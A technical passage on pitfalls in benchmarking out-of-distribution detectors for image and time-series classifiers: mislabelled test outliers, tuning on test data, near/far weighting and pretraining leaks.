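Borrowed images may not be OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) looked through 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet classifiers. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ignored unclear cases.

| Test set | Images that show an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
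| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy (other ImageNet classes) | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard (other ImageNet classes) | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the classes overlap by definition. Places has a class for hayfields and ImageNet has one for hay, and most of the fungi in Species are mushrooms, which are also an ImageNet class. Other images contain an ID object by accident, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra in a picture chosen for its stripes.

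To see how much this matters, let c be the share of ID images in the test set, a the share of those that the detector accepts, and f its true false positive rate on the remaining images. The measured rate is then

ca + (1 − c)f.

With c at 57%, as in Species, a detector that accepts 95% of ID images and no OOD images would have a measured FPR95 of 54%. Mislabelled images can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose one has a true FPR95 of 20% and accepts 95% of the mislabelled images, while the other has a true FPR95 of 40% but accepts only 60% of them because it misses objects in the background. The measured FPR95 would be 63% for the better detector and 51% for the worse one.

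Bitterwolf and colleagues give a real example of this, a picture of a flying fox with oranges behind it. Oranges are an ImageNet class, but flying foxes are not. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as an error in the test. A ResNet-50 wrongly guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success.

Removing the ID images from the Species sample lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points with the MSP score and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis score. The contamination had therefore made both scores look worse and made the difference between them look smaller.

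Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they inspected every image themselves. To help remember the 1,000 in-distribution classes, they displayed a classifier's five best guesses beside each image. They argue that manual inspection is unavoidable, because a program that could filter difficult OOD images would already be the detector the test is meant to find.

NINCO corrects the labels, but like the sets it replaces, it is not a random sample of OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the classes for variety and difficulty, and say there is no way to sample at random from the concepts that might occur in use. More than half of the classes come from the Species dataset. The team also dropped ambiguous images, which is fair to the detectors but removes a kind of input that occurs in real use.

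### Failures that an average hides

NINCO keeps its 64 classes separate, so researchers can see which outliers a detector misses. The best detector by average FPR95, a Mahalanobis score on a pretrained vision transformer, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution. Classifiers often confuse these seals with sea lions. The detector also accepted 91% of cat-faced spiders and 84% of doughnuts. The fur seals are hard but not impossible to recognise, since a transformer trained on a larger set of ImageNet classes, including fur seals, identified 92% of them.

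Bitterwolf and colleagues also propose 17 "unit tests" made of simple synthetic images, such as plain black ones. A detector fails a unit test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis score on a ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, accepted every black, white and grey image, while the MSP score on the same network accepted none. Three feature-based scores (Mahalanobis, a variant of it, and ViM) each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, although they otherwise did well on natural photographs. A blocked or broken camera can produce a black image, so a developer who tested only on photographs could miss a fairly likely failure.

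### Separate outliers for tuning and testing

A test can also give a false result if the researcher used its outliers to build the detector. ODIN, a detector from 2017, divides the classifier's logits by a constant called the temperature and slightly alters each input before scoring it. Its designers chose the temperature and the size of the alteration using samples from the OOD test sets. Zhang and colleagues list three other detectors tuned this way, including the original Mahalanobis detector, and warn that such results are overoptimistic.

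*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, by Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, measured how misleading it can be to tune and test a detector on outliers from the same source, as the usual two-dataset test does. Each experiment used three datasets: one for ID data, one for the outliers that set the detector's threshold and other settings, and one for the test outliers. They ran all 308 compatible combinations of three datasets and compared the results with those of the two-dataset test.

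An ordinary binary classifier was almost perfect in the two-dataset test, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on outliers from a third dataset, where guessing would score 50%. In general, detectors with more freedom to fit the tuning outliers lost the most accuracy. On larger and more varied images, the detectors' average accuracies ranged from 60% to 78%. ODIN was the most accurate on these images, so its earlier success did not come only from tuning on the test data.

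Part of the fall in accuracy may come from badly placed thresholds rather than bad ranking, because the detector's threshold was tuned on different outliers. Setting the threshold from ID data would avoid some of this loss. The study's three-dataset design has held up better than its figures, which come from networks dating from 2014 and 2015 and images no larger than 96 by 96 pixels.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar separation in OpenOOD v1.5, using different classes for the outliers in training, tuning and testing. In the first version of the benchmark, the training and test outlier classes overlapped, which they say turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

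Tuning and test outliers can come from the same dataset even when their classes don't overlap. For ImageNet, the tuning outliers are a held-out part of OpenImage-O, and the rest is a test set. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the tuning outliers come from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, which also supplies test images. The training outliers for these two datasets come from 597 other ImageNet classes.

In the 2022 experiments with OpenImages as the outliers, outlier exposure helped much more on far OOD data than on near OOD data. In OpenOOD v1.5, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the opposite happened. Outlier exposure raised AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3% on near data and from 77.8% to 81.4% on far data. This reversal may have occurred because the detector in OpenOOD v1.5 had trained on pictures from the same collection as Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets. The near figure averages both test sets,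 so it cannot confirm this explanation.

### Near, far and other shifts

OpenOOD v1.5 reports results on near and far OOD data separately. For the CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by content, counting pictures of other objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet has too many classes to do this, so they called a test set near if its outliers were hard to detect. The near outliers for ImageNet are therefore harder to detect by definition, but the grouping still helps to show which detectors handle them better.

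Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this circularity by measuring how far each OOD dataset lies from the ID data in the feature space of CLIP. The distance depends on the ID data, as it should, so images of house numbers are at a middle distance from the CIFAR datasets but far from Tiny ImageNet. Three versions of CLIP ordered the datasets similarly on most of the measures, but OOD data that lies close to the ID data in CLIP's feature space may not be hard for a detector to identify.

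The table gives AUROC in OpenOOD v1.5 for three scores that need no retraining. KNN is a nearest-neighbour score, and ASH removes and rescales some of a network's activations before scoring.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

Of the three detectors, KNN performs best on near out-of-distribution data for CIFAR-10 and worst for ImageNet, and the reverse is true of ASH. Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best on every benchmark.

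The near-OOD figures for ImageNet also have a ceiling below 100%. They average results on NINCO and SSB-hard, and about 42% of SSB-hard images show ID objects. If a perfect detector scored those images like any other ID images, it would rank them correctly half the time, so its AUROC on SSB-hard would be about 79%. Even with a perfect result on NINCO, its near-OOD average would be about 90%. Current detectors are therefore closer to the best possible result than the figures suggest.

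These results are from 2023, when ASH already reached 82.2% on near outliers for ImageNet, using a network trained with heavily altered images. The four detectors trained on all of ImageNet in the 2025 SynOOD comparison did no better. RecOE, from 2026, appears to be an advance, but it still accepts about two in five near outliers.

The test sets have changed too. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, a manually curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes. Detectors also rank differently on specialised benchmarks. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, feature-based scores lead on OpenMIBOOD, a medical imaging benchmark, while no score beat MSP across all sources of failure in another medical benchmark.

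Most of these tests use new classes as outliers. BROAD, a 2023 benchmark by Guille-Escuret and colleagues, also covers other kinds of shift, and detectors that did well on new classes were inconsistent on these. OpenOOD v1.5 has a "full-spectrum" test that adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes to the ID data. A detector should accept these pictures, but all the current detectors struggled with this. A detector that flags every unusual picture can do well in the standard test and still reject a blurred photograph of a dog that the classifier would have recognised.

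### Leaks through model choice and pretraining

Information about the test data can reach a model through decisions that researchers make outside training. The DomainBed benchmark, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, leaves out one domain at a time, trains models on the others and tests them on the one left out. According to Yu and colleagues, it uses the same random search over settings for every method, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend choosing among those settings with validation data from the training domains.

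Suppose a researcher trains 20 versions of a model that look equally good on the training domains. On a new domain, their accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the researcher picks the version with the highest accuracy on the new domain, that accuracy will average about 73.7%. A developer with no data from that domain can't make this choice and should expect 70%. The extra 3.7 points come from access to the target data, and a method with more settings to try would gain more.

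Some of the advantage is available without target data. When the proportions of groups in a dataset change between training and use, knowing which group each validation example belongs to helps a lot in choosing a model. Yu and colleagues report that a simpler rule, picking the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, was quite effective on the SubpopBench benchmark and requires no group labels.

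Pretraining can also leak information about the test. Web-scale training data may already contain the image styles that standard tests treat as new, a problem Mayilvahanan and colleagues raise in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*.

For OOD detection, a test isn't always invalid because its unknown classes appeared in the pretraining data. A doughnut is still outside a classifier's list of classes even if the network saw doughnuts in pretraining, and a developer may welcome any help this gives the detector. But the test then measures how well the detector recognises familiar things that are missing from the list, not how it would respond to a product that didn't exist when pretraining ended.

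Bitterwolf and colleagues tested whether pretraining on some of NINCO's classes makes those classes easier to detect. Some of the classes overlap with ImageNet-21K, a larger collection often used for pretraining. They compared a model with and without this pretraining, and detection improved on the overlapping classes by an amount not substantially different from the improvement on the others. Models with other kinds of large-scale pretraining, including CLIP, were among the most accurate classifiers in their comparison but were surprisingly poor at detection. Exposure to more data therefore doesn't guarantee good detection, though a check on one labelled collection can't rule out leaks through pretraining data taken from the web.

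### Keeping auxiliary and test outliers apart

A stricter protocol for detectors that train on collected outliers separates whole kinds of shift. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) used 158 time-series datasets of types such as heartbeats, hand movements and sound. Each dataset serves in turn as the ID data. Other datasets of the same type are near OOD data, and datasets of different types are far OOD data.

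A detector tested on near outliers can train only on far ones, and vice versa. For example, if the ID data are heartbeats and the test outliers are other heartbeat recordings, the training outliers might be movements and sound. The table gives FPR95 for the team's own detector on single-channel and multi-channel series. The last column shows the results when blending with MixOE is added.

| Series and test outliers | No outliers in training | Outliers from the other group | With blending |
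|---|---|---|---|
| Single-channel, near | 12.91% | 12.56% | 12.54% |
| Single-channel, far | 2.12% | 1.90% | 1.92% |
| Multi-channel, near | 6.05% | 4.94% | 4.88% |
| Multi-channel, far | 3.30% | 4.21% | 3.03% |

Training on outliers improved detection by about one point at most, and in one case made it worse until the team added blending. The gains were much smaller than in the image experiments, where the training outliers were often closer to the test outliers. The comparison isn't exact, because this detector already made few errors and had less room to improve. Lunardi and colleagues also note that the pool of near outliers is smaller and less varied than the far pool, which puts the detectors tested on far data at a disadvantage.

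The protocol doesn't remove every shortcut. To give all series the same shape, it stretches or shortens OOD series to the length of the ID series and copies channels when an OOD series has too few. A detector could learn that repeated channels never occur in ID data, much as image detectors can exploit artefacts of resizing.

Treating every other dataset as OOD may also mislabel some data. The single-channel archive includes FreezerRegularTrain and FreezerSmallTrain, which have the same series length, number of classes and number of test examples. Judging by their names and sizes, they differ only in how much training data they have. If so, a detector trained on one should accept data from the other, but the test would count this as an error. The archive has few such pairs, so the effect on the averages is probably small.

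### What a benchmark average estimates

Even with clean labels and no leaks, the result depends on how much of each kind of outlier the test contains. AUROC compares random pairs of inputs, so if a share w of the outliers is near and the rest are far, the overall figure is

w × (near AUROC) + (1 − w) × (far AUROC).

With the ImageNet figures from OpenOOD v1.5, this gives 85.23 − 9.21w for MSP and 90.18 − 19.08w for KNN. The two are equal when w is about 50%.

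| Share of near outliers | MSP | KNN | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.3% | 88.3% | KNN |
| 50% | 80.6% | 80.6% | Neither |
| 90% | 76.9% | 73.0% | MSP |

The detectors and images are the same in every row. KNN is the better choice for a developer who expects mostly strange pictures, and MSP is better for one who expects unlisted animals that look like listed ones.

A benchmark has to choose a value of w, the weight on near test sets, even if only implicitly. For ImageNet, OpenOOD v1.5 has two near test sets and three far ones. Weighting every test set equally puts w at 40%, and KNN beats MSP by 82.5% to 81.5%. Weighting every image equally puts w at about 64%, largely because SSB-hard, a near set, has 49,000 images. If the group averages held for the pooled images, MSP would win by about 79.4% to 78.1%. The winner would then depend on the relative sizes of the test sets, which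 are unrelated to how often a camera will capture each kind of image.

FPR95 behaves the same way, because its threshold depends only on the ID data. For either measure, a benchmark average estimates performance on one particular P_out, the mixture of test sets that the benchmark's makers assembled, weighted by how they average the results. More images from the same sources would not remove the bias, just as more public requests did not remove it in the earlier recall calculation.

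A developer who knows roughly which kinds of outlier to expect can reweight the separate results if the benchmark publishes them. A developer who doesn't know can still get a range from them. If the outliers in deployment are some mixture of the near and far groups, KNN's AUROC will lie between 71.1% and 90.2%, and MSP's between 76.0% and 85.2%. Either detector's AUROC can fall outside its range on outliers unlike anything in the benchmark, such as a black frame from a broken camera.
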